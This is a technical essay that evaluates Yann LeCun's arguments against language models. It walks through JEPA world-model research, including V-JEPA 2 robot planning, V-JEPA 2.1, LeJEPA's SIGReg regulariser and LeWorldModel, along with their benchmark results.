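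In November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in her field (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). One is an algorithm for linear programming, which means finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps it takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. This disproof was checked in Lean. In the same month, mathematicians used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers.

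LeCun could reply that the models trained for mathematics. In his ECCV keynote he said that anyone who can do a task only after training for it is applying a recipe, and that the measure of intelligence is how fast a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of them it can learn. This is his most testable claim on the subject, and ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing it. The benchmark puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments where it must work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. About a week later, at Brown, LeCun asked why AI systems could not solve new problems the first time they saw them, and on this test they could not. Mowshowitz reported that by November Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with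 a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so part of its success depends on the software around the model.

These results refute both the 2024 claim that language models are not good at reasoning and mathematics and the use of the error formula as a ceiling on what such models can do. LeCun said at Davos in January 2026 that language models succeed "because language is easy" (Fortune, 2026). It is hard to see what would count against this explanation, because if the Riemann hypothesis turns out to have been an easy kind of problem, "easy" means little more than "solved by a language model".

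### How much data a child sees

LeCun's argument about data compares the text that a model learns from with what reaches a child's brain through the eyes. He multiplies the 16,000 hours that a child is awake in its first four years by 2 million optic nerve fibres and by the number of bytes that each fibre carries per second. He has revised the figures since 2024:

| | 2024 slides | 2026 slides |
|---|---|---|
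| Training text, in tokens | 1 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Training text, in bytes | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bytes per second in each nerve fibre | 10 | 1 |
| What the child sees, in bytes | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

In 2024 LeCun estimated that a four-year-old had seen about 50 times as much data as a language model. His estimates for the two are now nearly equal, mostly because he cut his figure for the nerve fibre to a tenth. He still concludes that the child has seen more, but a 20% margin is far too small to support this when the estimates are so rough.

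The comparison would prove little even with a bigger margin. Many of the visual bytes repeat, because successive moments of vision are almost the same. If a good encoder should discard most visual detail, as LeCun argues for JEPA, the number of bytes reaching the eye is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them. Children born blind get no visual data and still learn to speak and reason. Current models also train on images as well as text.

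LeCun's argument survives only as a narrower point about efficiency. By his estimate, a person would need about 400,000 years to read the text a language model is trained on, yet a teenager learns to drive with some 20 hours of practice. Nobody has explained that difference. But LeCun never said which abilities a model trained on 10¹⁴ bytes of text must lack, so the comparison yields no testable prediction.

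### Robots and cars

At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, LeCun said that language models can pass the bar exam and write code but are "completely useless, essentially" on real signals such as video from industrial sensors (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*). At ECCV in September, he again acknowledged their success at coding, the bar exam and the mathematics olympiad, but asked where the general household robot and the Level 5 car, which could drive itself anywhere a human could, were. He said the cars that come closest depend on a lot of hand engineering, including explicit world models, rather than on imitating huge numbers of human drivers.

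LeCun has not changed these tests. Both the dishwasher and the Level 5 car were in his 2024 slides, and by December 2026 neither the household robot nor the Level 5 car had arrived, so the record has not refuted this part of his argument.

"Completely useless" is too strong. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is not reliable enough for a robot in a real kitchen, which is also less orderly than a simulator. But the models were not built to control robots, and LeCun's argument implies that they should have managed very little.

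Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 the same month. In a proof of concept, a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The first model in the series, in 2025, was Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.0 with robot actions added as a new kind of output, so this line of work began with the kind of model LeCun advises researchers to abandon. But packing parts on a production line is a single task in a controlled setting, so the result is little evidence of how well a robot would do at a task like clearing the dinner table in an unfamiliar home.

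The lack of a household robot is also no evidence for LeCun's alternative, because nobody has built one with a JEPA either. The two-level planner described earlier only moved cups and boxes with one robot arm in a laboratory.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found a company on this view. He told the RAISE audience that Mark Zuckerberg had backed his work on world models, but that Meta's AI organisation had turned to catching up on language models. He also said that the uses he had in mind, such as controlling power plants and drug manufacturing, did not suit a consumer company. His company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), has its headquarters in Paris. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who co-founded the health-AI company Nabla, is chief executive. In March 2026 AMI Labs announced a seed round of $1.03 billion at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion,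 according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), which put its staff in June at roughly a dozen. On its website the company promises systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe. It lists industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare as uses.

The company had shipped no product by June. In September Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said it was in a "research and building phase" and did not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. So far its public output is research. LeCun's Brown slides credit members of the team with I-JEPA, V-JEPA and several methods for preventing collapse, though they did much of that work at Meta before the company existed. In late May LeCun's wider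 research circle posted two preprints. One gives a formal proof about what JEPA training achieves, and the other presents a benchmark on which current world models were brittle.

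## V-JEPA 2: a video model used to plan robot movements

Before LeCun left Meta, he and his colleagues there tested part of his design on real robots. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a JEPA on more than a million hours of video, most of it from YouTube. They then trained a second network on recordings of a robot arm to predict how each movement changes the camera's view. They used the two networks together to make robots grasp and move cups and boxes in two laboratories that had contributed no training data.

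The system has a perception module, a world model and a search over actions. It lacks the critic, the configurator and the latent variable of the 2022 design, and a person has to supply each goal as a photograph.

### Filling in the hidden parts of a video

A training clip is four seconds of video, sampled at four frames per second to give 16 frames. The program cuts it into 2,048 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep. It then hides large regions for the whole length of the clip, so that the network cannot fill a gap by copying the same spot in the previous frame. The encoder turns the visible patches into representations. The predictor, a much smaller network of 22 million parameters, uses these and the positions of the hidden patches to compute a representation for each hidden patch.

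A second encoder, the target encoder, processes the complete clip and supplies the representations that the predictor should have produced. The loss is

loss = ‖P(E(x), Δ) − sg(T(y))‖₁

where x is the clip with parts hidden, y the complete clip, E the encoder, P the predictor, T the target encoder, and Δ marks the positions of the hidden patches. The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. The lists (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.3) are 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 apart by this measure. Only the hidden patches count towards the loss.

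The letters sg stand for "stop gradient". Backpropagation treats the target as a fixed number and changes only the weights of E and P. The target encoder gets its weights θ_T from a running average of the encoder's weights θ_E:

θ_T ← 0.99925 θ_T + 0.00075 θ_E

If the encoder suddenly stopped changing, the target encoder would take about 920 training steps to close half the gap.

This recipe does not rule out collapse, since the loss would still be zero if every patch got the same representation, but each training step tends to push the encoders away from it. Suppose the target encoder currently gives 0.9 for a patch of kitchen and 0.1 for a patch of beach. If the encoder gave the same output for both scenes, the predictor could not tell them apart, and its best guess would be wrong by 0.4 on average. The encoder can lower the loss by keeping the scenes distinct, and the target encoder, which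 follows it, then keeps them distinct too. Without the stopped gradient, training could also lower the loss by moving both targets to 0.5.

That reasoning covers a single step in which the targets already differ. It doesn't rule out the differences shrinking a little at each step until none are left. Assran and colleagues don't prove that this can't happen, and the evidence that it doesn't is that their trained encoders are useful.

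JEPA training can also work without the averaged encoder. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained a target encoder to predict missing pixels, then froze it and trained a new encoder to predict its representations. Because the target is frozen, it cannot collapse along with the new encoder. With the same amount of training computation, the new encoders scored higher than V-JEPA 2's, even when the frozen encoder was small and mediocre. This complicates LeCun's argument, since the first stage relies on the pixel prediction he wants to avoid.

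### What the extra scale added

The training set, VideoMix22M, has 22 million samples, including a million still images, each repeated to make a motionless video. To build it, Assran and colleagues split the YouTube videos into 316 million scenes and kept 115 million that resembled clips from the training sets of four standard benchmarks. A 300-million-parameter encoder was 1.4 points more accurate when trained on the selected YouTube scenes than on the unselected ones. The researchers excluded the benchmarks' test videos from the pool, but the selection still favours scenes like those in the benchmarks, so scores on them may overstate how well the encoder does elsewhere.

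Starting from an encoder on the scale of the original V-JEPA of 2024, the researchers made four changes and measured the average accuracy on six tests of image and video classification:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| From 2 million to 22 million videos | 1.0 |
| From 300 million to 1 billion parameters | 1.5 |
| From 90,000 to 252,000 training steps | 0.8 |
| Longer clips and sharper images | 0.7 |

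The average rose by 4.0 points to 88.2%, which removed about a quarter of the errors. Each change helped, but training on eleven times as much video added only one point. Training on long, high-resolution clips throughout would have taken one graphics processor about 60 years. The researchers used short, low-resolution clips until the last 12,000 training steps, which cut the time by a factor of 8.4, to about seven years.

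To test an encoder, Assran and colleagues froze it and trained a small classifier on its representations of labelled examples. V-JEPA 2 did best where the label depends on movement. On Something-Something v2, which contains short clips of people doing things like throwing or uncovering an object, it reached 77.3%. InternVideo2, a video encoder trained largely by matching clips with text, reached 69.7%, and DINOv2, a self-supervised image encoder, reached 50.7%. On ImageNet, where the task is to classify single images, V-JEPA 2 scored 85.1% and SigLIP 2, trained on captioned images, scored 88.0%. The encoders learned from different data, so, as they acknowledge, the scores compare whole systems and not just training methods.

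Epic-Kitchens-100 tests prediction more directly. It has 100 hours of cooking filmed from the cook's point of view in 45 kitchens, and the model must choose the next action from 3,568 possibilities one second before it starts. V-JEPA 2 had the right answer among its first five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action. The best earlier system, PlausiVL, which builds on a language model and has eight times as many parameters, scored 27.6%. V-JEPA 2 was less accurate when it had to predict actions more than a second ahead.

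The researchers also connected the encoder to Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and trained the combination to answer questions about videos. The combined model set new records for its size on five of seven benchmarks. So one practical use of LeCun's video encoder is to give a language model better visual input.

### Prediction error as a measure of surprise

When a model predicts video, its error measures how far an event departs from the prediction. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) used this error to test the first V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. The method comes from developmental psychology. Infants tend to look longer at scenes that break the rules of physics, which psychologists take as a sign that the infants expected something else.

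The researchers gave the model pairs of videos that differ in one event. In one pair, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out the other side or never reappears. At each moment, the model predicts the representations of the coming frames from the past ones. The "surprise" is the L1 distance between these predictions and the encoder's representations of the actual frames. The video with the higher average surprise counts as the impossible one. With two videos to choose from, random guessing would be right half the time.

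V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the benchmark IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, a model that predicts pixels, did only marginally better than networks with random weights, as did two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70% on every property the researchers measured in that experiment. They conclude that a machine can learn what is physically possible by observation, without the built-in expectations that some psychologists believe infants have.

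The scores are somewhat flattering because the researchers chose, for each method and physical property, the number of past frames that gave the best result. They say the figures show the best achievable performance. The comparison with language models is also uneven, because those models give no surprise score and had to pick the impossible video from a pair. Both language models date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

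V-JEPA's successes were also uneven. It was good at noticing that an object had vanished or changed shape, but it did no better than an untrained network on collisions or on objects that pass through solid ones. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a model may have to act on objects to learn about them. Interactions between objects are among the most important events to predict for a robot that has to grip things.

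*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) plotted the surprise of several V-JEPA models frame by frame and found that the curves for the possible and impossible videos in a pair had nearly the same shape. A pair counts as correct if the impossible video has the higher average surprise, even if the averages are, say, 0.501 and 0.500, and the paper calls this measure "highly sensitive to noise". Noise alone cannot explain 98% on IntPhys, since it would pull the score towards 50%. But a small, consistent difference in average surprise does not show that the impossible event caused it. A stricter test would check whether surprise rises where the violation occurs, and *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes a localised evaluation of this kind.

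IntPhys 2 (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) sets the same kind of test in more complex synthetic environments. Most of the models tested scored about as well as guessing, while people were almost always right. The 98% score therefore seems to depend a good deal on how simple the original videos were.

### Adding the robot's actions

A planner needs a record of actions, which the internet videos lack. For the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters. They trained it on less than 62 hours of video from DROID, a collection of robot-arm recordings that Zhang and colleagues later used for their hierarchical model. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

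The paper calls these videos unlabelled because the researchers used no task descriptions, rewards or marks for success, and they included failed attempts. But the recordings contain seven numbers for every frame: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. The change in these numbers from one frame to the next serves as the action. This stage therefore learns from actions as well as video, though it needs far less data than the first stage.

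The predictor takes the representations of the frames so far, the gripper's states and the actions, and predicts the representation of the next frame. One part of its loss compares each prediction with the encoder's representation of the real next frame. For the other part, the predictor takes its own output as input and predicts a second step, which is also compared with the encoder's representation of the real frame. This gives the predictor some training on imperfect inputs. Collapse is not a danger because the encoder is frozen, which keeps the targets fixed.

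The researchers trained a separate network to turn representations back into pictures so they could see what the predictor had learned. They gave V-JEPA 2-AC the same arm movements twice, once with the gripper closed around a cup and once with it open. The predicted cup moved with the arm in the first case and stayed where it was in the second. In another sequence, errors built up until the predicted cup was slightly too low in the last frame.

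### How the cross-entropy method finds an action

The robot's goal is a photograph, for example of the gripper holding the cup. The encoder turns it into a representation z_goal, and the energy of a sequence of T actions is

energy(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where z represents the current camera image and s is the gripper's current state. The energy is the L1 distance between the state that the model predicts after the last action and the state in the photograph.

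V-JEPA 2-AC looks for low-energy actions with the cross-entropy method, a search technique that Reuven Rubinstein published in 1997. It does not use the slope of the energy. One round works as follows:

1. The program draws a set of random candidate actions from a bell curve with a certain mean and spread for each number in the action.
2. The predictor computes the state that would follow each candidate, and the program computes its energy.
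3. The program keeps the few candidates with the lowest energy and discards the rest.
4. It moves the mean of the bell curve to the mean of those few, and sets the spread to theirs.

The next round draws from the new curve. After the last round the program returns the mean.

The energy (y − 2)², lowest at y = 2, shows how this goes. Suppose the program draws five guesses per round, keeps the best two, and starts from a mean of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1:

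| Round | Guesses | Best two | New mean | New spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2, −0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 | 0.9, 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 | 1.4, 1.7 | 1.55 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 | 1.7, 1.8 | 1.75 | 0.05 |

The guesses approach 2, but their spread shrinks so fast that the search may stall before reaching it. Larger samples make this less likely. V-JEPA 2-AC draws 800 candidates per round, keeps the best ten and runs ten rounds. In the main trials it planned only one action ahead, so each action required 8,000 runs of the predictor and took 16 seconds on a single graphics processor. The robot then carried out the action, took a new picture and planned again, as in model predictive control.

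The robot takes a new picture after every move, so it can correct a good deal of inaccuracy in its plans. In one test where the arm had to move 10 centimetres sideways, the lowest-energy movement was about 5 centimetres in that direction. The planned distance was too short, but the robot could correct it using the next picture. In all three reaching tasks for which Assran and colleagues plotted the distance, the gripper ended less than 4 centimetres from its target.

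### The robot trials

Both laboratories used the same type of arm, a Franka Panda, with one ordinary low-resolution camera. Neither the robots nor the rooms appear in DROID, and the researchers collected no data on site. In each laboratory they ran ten trials per task, varying factors such as the starting pose and the object's position. For most tasks the robot got a single goal picture. For picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere, it got three, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The program worked towards the first picture for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four.

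The researchers compared V-JEPA 2-AC with two other models. Octo is a policy network that learned by imitating more than a million recorded robot trajectories, and the researchers trained it further on all of DROID. Cosmos is Nvidia's video generator, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 20 million hours of video. The researchers then trained it on DROID with actions and planned with it by the same method as V-JEPA 2-AC, but only in the second laboratory.

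| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | not tested | 60% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | not tested | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
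| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

Each task had 20 trials across the two laboratories, so 65% means 13 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 43% and 82%. Octo's 15% on the same task is three successes, so the difference is too large to be explained by chance. A difference between 70% and 75% is only one trial. The small number of trials may also explain why the robot placed the cup more often than it grasped it in the separate grasping task.

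V-JEPA 2-AC's lead over Octo is good evidence that planning with a world model can work in an unfamiliar room with little robot data. V-JEPA 2-AC trained on 23,000 robot trajectories, a small fraction of the number used to train Octo. But Octo was already a year old, and the paper doesn't compare V-JEPA 2-AC with any newer policy.

The comparison with Cosmos is mostly about speed. Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action, even though it considered only 80 candidates per round, a tenth as many as V-JEPA 2-AC. It needed about 0.3 seconds per candidate, 150 times as long as V-JEPA 2-AC's 0.002 seconds. Placing a cup takes 18 actions, which is over an hour with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. This supports LeCun's claim that a planner should not waste effort on generating pixels. It is harder to tell whether predicting representations is also more accurate, because Cosmos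 had so many fewer candidates to choose from. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot before, so a team with more practice might have got better results from it.

In the most impressive task, people did part of the planning. They decided that the robot should first hold the cup, then bring it near the destination, then put it down, and they photographed each stage. In the later work on two-level planning, a planner built on V-JEPA 2 failed every time when it was given only the final picture.

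The encoder's representations of a scene can also help a robot without any search over actions. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) added V-JEPA 2's representations to a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Success rose by 7.4% on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and by 6.7% on its harder variant, LIBERO-plus. On a real task of putting a bowl on a plate, the policy with the representations, trained on a fifth as many demonstrations, beat the one without them.

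### Camera position, range and goals

The least obvious of the three limits that Assran and colleagues list for the robot system is its sensitivity to camera position. V-JEPA 2-AC is not given the camera's position, so it must infer from the image which direction is "forward" for the arm, even though the robot's base is often out of view. The researchers tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked, and used it for all the experiments.

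To measure the problem, they moved the camera around the table, had the arm make 200 random movements at each position, and compared each real movement with the one the model inferred from the pictures before and after. The inferred directions were rotated relative to the real ones, by an angle that grew almost in proportion to the camera's angle around the table. If the model is off by 30 degrees, a planned 10-centimetre forward movement takes the arm 8.7 centimetres forward and 5 centimetres to the side. Because the error is nearly a pure rotation, a robot could measure it with a few random movements and correct for it. The researchers describe this correction but did not use it.

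The second limit is how far ahead the system can plan, because errors add up and the search grows exponentially with the number of steps. The third is that the system needs a picture of the goal. Asking someone to clear a table is much easier than giving them a photograph of the table already cleared. The researchers hope to connect the system to a language model so that it can take goals in words.

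### V-JEPA 2.1

In March 2026, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues published *V-JEPA 2.1*, a successor meant to address the lack of usable detail about individual places in the picture in V-JEPA 2's representations. When a simple read-out used the representations of a 300-million-parameter encoder to estimate the distance to each point in a room, its average error was 0.682 metres. The researchers attributed this weakness to the loss, which counted only hidden patches. They argued that the encoder could therefore use the representations of visible patches to store general information about the scene instead of what was at each spot.

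The researchers also applied the loss to visible patches. The depth error fell to 0.474 metres, but accuracy on Something-Something dropped from 72.8% to 62.5%. The network could now lower part of its loss by copying what it saw. Applying the loss at several layers inside the encoder as well as at the end brought accuracy back to 72.1%. The researchers then replaced the million still images in the training data with 142 million and enlarged the encoder to 2 billion parameters. After a final phase of training on sharper images and longer clips, the largest model had a depth error of 0.307 metres, less than half the 0.642 metres of the largest V-JEPA 2 model.

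The gains were small on the tests where V-JEPA 2 had been strongest. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 77.7% on Something-Something and 40.8% on Epic-Kitchens, up from 77.3% and 39.7%. With the new recipe, a model the same size as V-JEPA 2 (1 billion parameters) scored slightly lower than V-JEPA 2 on both.

The better sense of depth helped the robot. Mur-Labadia and colleagues trained a new action-conditioned predictor on DROID and repeated three of the tasks with a cup, ten trials each. With the old planning settings, the robot grasped the cup in seven trials, compared with six for V-JEPA 2. When it planned eight steps ahead with fewer candidates, it succeeded in eight, whereas V-JEPA 2 had got worse when it planned further ahead. Each action took 14 seconds to plan, on a faster processor than in the original trials. The 20% improvement in grasping reported in the abstract amounts to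 two more successes in ten trials, and the success rate for picking up and placing stayed at 80%. The remaining failures came from the gripper, which closed too early or opened slightly on the way and dropped the cup.

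## LeJEPA and LeWorldModel: training without collapse

V-JEPA's safeguards against collapse, the stopped gradient and the averaged target encoder, work in practice, but there is no proof that they prevent it. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare the search for such safeguards to "a game of Whac-A-Mole".

The training loss does not show how good a model is either, since it can fall simply because the targets have become easier to predict. Balestriero and LeCun write that in recent JEPAs the loss correlates weakly with accuracy on later tasks and may not fall steadily. Researchers therefore have to check each model on labelled data, although the method is meant to work without labels.

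### What VICReg misses

VICReg replaces these safeguards with its variance and covariance penalties. For a batch of representations with D components each, they are

variance penalty = (1/D) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − stdⱼ)

covariance penalty = (1/(D(D − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} Cᵢⱼ²

where stdⱼ is the standard deviation of component j across the batch and Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of components i and j.

A world model may need more than this. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, present EB-JEPA, a set of small examples that each train on one graphics processor in a few hours. In one of them, a simulated agent has to get from one room to another, and the wall between the rooms is in a different place in each episode. The loss has the prediction error, the two VICReg penalties, a term that keeps successive representations similar,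 and an inverse-dynamics term. The researchers removed each of the last four in turn:

| Term removed | Goals reached |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Variance | 47% |
| Covariance | 46% |
| Similarity of successive representations | 61% |
| Inverse dynamics | 1% |

Terver and colleagues attribute the last failure to spurious correlations. The wall is probably the source, since it never moves within an episode but differs between episodes. If an encoder represents the wall and ignores the agent, its representations can be predicted perfectly and still vary enough across the batch to satisfy VICReg. Zhang and colleagues' robot-arm model failed in the same way.

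VICReg can also miss a partial collapse. Suppose a representation is a pair of numbers (a, b), where a comes from a standard bell curve and b is either a or −a, depending on a coin toss. Plotted, the pairs form an X. Both components have a standard deviation of 1, and their covariance is zero because the two arms of the X cancel. The variance and covariance penalties are therefore both zero, even though b adds only the result of a coin toss to the information in a.

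### Why a Gaussian

Balestriero and LeCun argue that the best distribution of representations for tasks not known in advance is an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction.

The argument for roundness is based on linear probes, which predict a label as a weighted sum of the representation's components. The error in each fitted weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its component. If two components each have variance 1, the errors add up to 1 + 1 = 2 in some unit. If the variances are 1.8 and 0.2, which have the same total, the errors add up to 0.56 + 5 = 5.56, because the second component varies too little for its weight to be estimated well.

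The reason for choosing a Gaussian shape comes from classifiers that use the nearest labelled examples. Their bias grows with how sharply the density of the points changes, and for a given total variance, the density changes least sharply in an isotropic Gaussian.

This is a worst-case result. For any uneven spread, there is some task on which a regularised linear probe does worse than it would with an even spread, but the probe does better on tasks that depend only on the high-variance components. A Gaussian is the safe choice when the tasks are unknown, though a designer who knows them might prefer another shape.

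### How SIGReg works

Testing directly whether points in hundreds of dimensions follow a Gaussian is expensive. Balestriero and LeCun's regulariser, SIGReg (Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization), tests one dimension at a time:

1. The program takes the representations of a batch of images, say 128 lists of numbers.
2. It draws random directions in the space of representations, 1,024 in the recommended setting, and projects every representation onto each of them. This gives 128 single numbers per direction.
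3. For each direction, it measures how far those numbers are from a standard bell curve, using the Epps–Pulley test from 1983.
4. It averages the results over all directions, and this average is the penalty.

The Epps–Pulley statistic for N projected numbers p is

T = N ∫ |φ(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

where φ(t) is the average of cos(tp) + i sin(tp) over the numbers and w(t) is a weight that fades as t moves away from zero. For a perfect standard bell curve, φ(t) is exactly exp(−t²/2), so T is zero. The program approximates the integral from 17 values of t between −5 and 5. When the numbers are symmetric around zero, the sines cancel and φ(t) is just the average cosine:

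| Projected numbers | φ(1) | φ(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bell curve | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Collapsed batch, all at 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X shape, projected onto a diagonal | 0.68 | 0.51 |

The X-shaped distribution passes the test along its horizontal and vertical axes. Along a diagonal, half of its points land exactly on 0 and the other half are spread too widely. The variance there is still 1, so only a test of the whole shape detects that the distribution isn't Gaussian.

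By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution that matches a Gaussian in every direction matches it completely. No program can test every direction, so SIGReg tests a new set at each training step. In Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, 16 new directions per step worked better than thousands of fixed ones. In another test, they used data that formed an X in two of its 512 dimensions, and SIGReg detected the X and reshaped it toward a Gaussian with 16 directions per step.

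LeJEPA uses the Epps–Pulley test partly because it is easy to train with. A test based on averages of powers, such as the mean, variance and skewness, can miss differences from the target distribution if it uses only a few powers, and its gradients explode if it uses many. VICReg is close to a test of this kind that uses only the mean and variance. Other standard tests sort the numbers, which is slow across many processors and doesn't give a smooth gradient. The Epps–Pulley test uses only averages of sines and cosines, and its gradients are bounded.

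The full LeJEPA loss is

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × SIGReg

with λ = 0.05 recommended. The program cuts two large and six small views out of each image, and the prediction error is the average squared distance from each view's representation to the mean of the two large ones. The method has no predictor, stopped gradient or averaged encoder.

### LeJEPA's results

Balestriero and LeCun trained about 50 small networks from eight architecture families on ten classes of ImageNet, and a linear probe on each frozen network reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy. The loss had a rank correlation with accuracy of about 85%, or about 99% after they divided it by λ to the power 0.4. They chose that power because it fitted the results best, so 85% is the fairer figure. Even at 85%, a researcher could use the loss to compare models without labels.

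On the full ImageNet, LeJEPA scored 77.1% with 0.3 billion parameters and 79% with a model of about twice that size. It also trained smoothly with 1.8 billion. V-JEPA 2's 85.1% is much higher, but V-JEPA 2 had 1 billion parameters and far more training data. A closer comparison is with I-JEPA, the image counterpart of V-JEPA, because both learned from the same ImageNet pictures. These are their average accuracies on eight other datasets, for probes trained on one labelled example per class, ten, or all of them:

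| Encoder | Parameters | Passes through the data | One example | Ten | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA, ViT-L | 304 million | 100 | 29.6% | 61.0% | 79.5% |
| LeJEPA, ConvNeXtV2-H | 660 million | 100 | 31.6% | 60.7% | 77.6% |
| I-JEPA | 632 million | 300 | 30.2% | 60.5% | 78.5% |
| I-JEPA, improved version | 632 million | 300 | 32.1% | 62.9% | 80.7% |

In Balestriero and LeCun's results, LeJEPA roughly ties with the original I-JEPA and trails the improved version by a small, consistent margin, although they write that it consistently outperforms I-JEPA. LeJEPA does need only a third as many passes through the data, and its smaller model is competitive with I-JEPA at half the size.

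LeJEPA compares more favourably with DINO, a family of image encoders that rely on an averaged "teacher" network. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) trained LeJEPA and the original DINO on ImageNet with the same code and schedule. They tested how well a linear probe could read off nine properties of a picture, such as an unusual pose or background. LeJEPA scored 0.677 and DINO 0.589, on a scale where 1 is perfect. DINOv2, trained on 142 million images, scored 0.656.

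LeJEPA also did well on images unlike ordinary photographs. Balestriero and LeCun trained a 21-million-parameter network from scratch on 11,000 galaxy images, and a linear probe then classified galaxies into ten types with 78.2% accuracy. The small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, trained on ordinary photographs, scored 67.6% and 71.4%. But on the 100 everyday object classes of CIFAR-100, the best small LeJEPA network trained on that dataset reached 70.4%, while a large I-JEPA model trained on ImageNet reached 86.9%.

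SIGReg's main advantage over VICReg is that it is easier to tune. On CIFAR-10, Terver and colleagues got a best accuracy of 91.0% with SIGReg and 90.1% with VICReg, but averaged 89.2% and 84.9% over all the settings they tried. SIGReg's single weight still needs tuning, since accuracy fell from 90.9% to 27.2% when they set it to a hundredth of its best value.

### LeWorldModel

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, used SIGReg to train a world model directly from pixels. V-JEPA 2-AC had avoided collapse by freezing its encoder, whereas LeWorldModel trains encoder and predictor together. Its loss has two terms:

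loss = ‖predicted next representation − actual next representation‖² + 0.1 × SIGReg

The encoder has about 5 million parameters and turns each video frame into 192 numbers. The predictor has about 10 million parameters and takes the last few representations and the actions as input. The model trains in a few hours on one GPU, using recordings of frames and actions without rewards.

Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with two other world models. PLDM also learns from pixels, but its loss has seven terms, most of them derived from VICReg, and six loss weights to tune. DINO-WM trains a predictor on top of a frozen DINOv2 encoder. All three used the cross-entropy method to search for actions that end near a goal image. On Push-T, where the task is to push a T-shaped block, LeWorldModel reached the goal in 96% of trials, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%. Each figure averages three training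 runs with 50 trials each, so LeWorldModel's lead over DINO-WM amounts to two trials in 50.

LeWorldModel also beat both rivals on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to reach a target position. DINO-WM did slightly better than LeWorldModel at moving a cube with a simulated robot arm, and both rivals did better on Two-Room, the simplest task. Each goal was only 25 time steps away from the starting state in the same recording.

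The gain in speed is larger. LeWorldModel planned in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM, because it describes each frame with a single list of numbers, while DINO-WM uses about 200 lists. With the same amount of computation, LeWorldModel was clearly better than DINO-WM on Push-T and the cube task.

The lead over PLDM may partly reflect tuning. Maes and colleagues searched 256 settings of PLDM's weights on Push-T and used the best one for all four tasks, whereas PLDM's creators had tuned it separately for each. When the planner used the gradient of the cost (with the Adam optimiser) instead of the cross-entropy method, LeWorldModel scored 84% and PLDM 80%. LeWorldModel is also sensitive to training choices. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, its score on Push-T fell from 96% to 78%.

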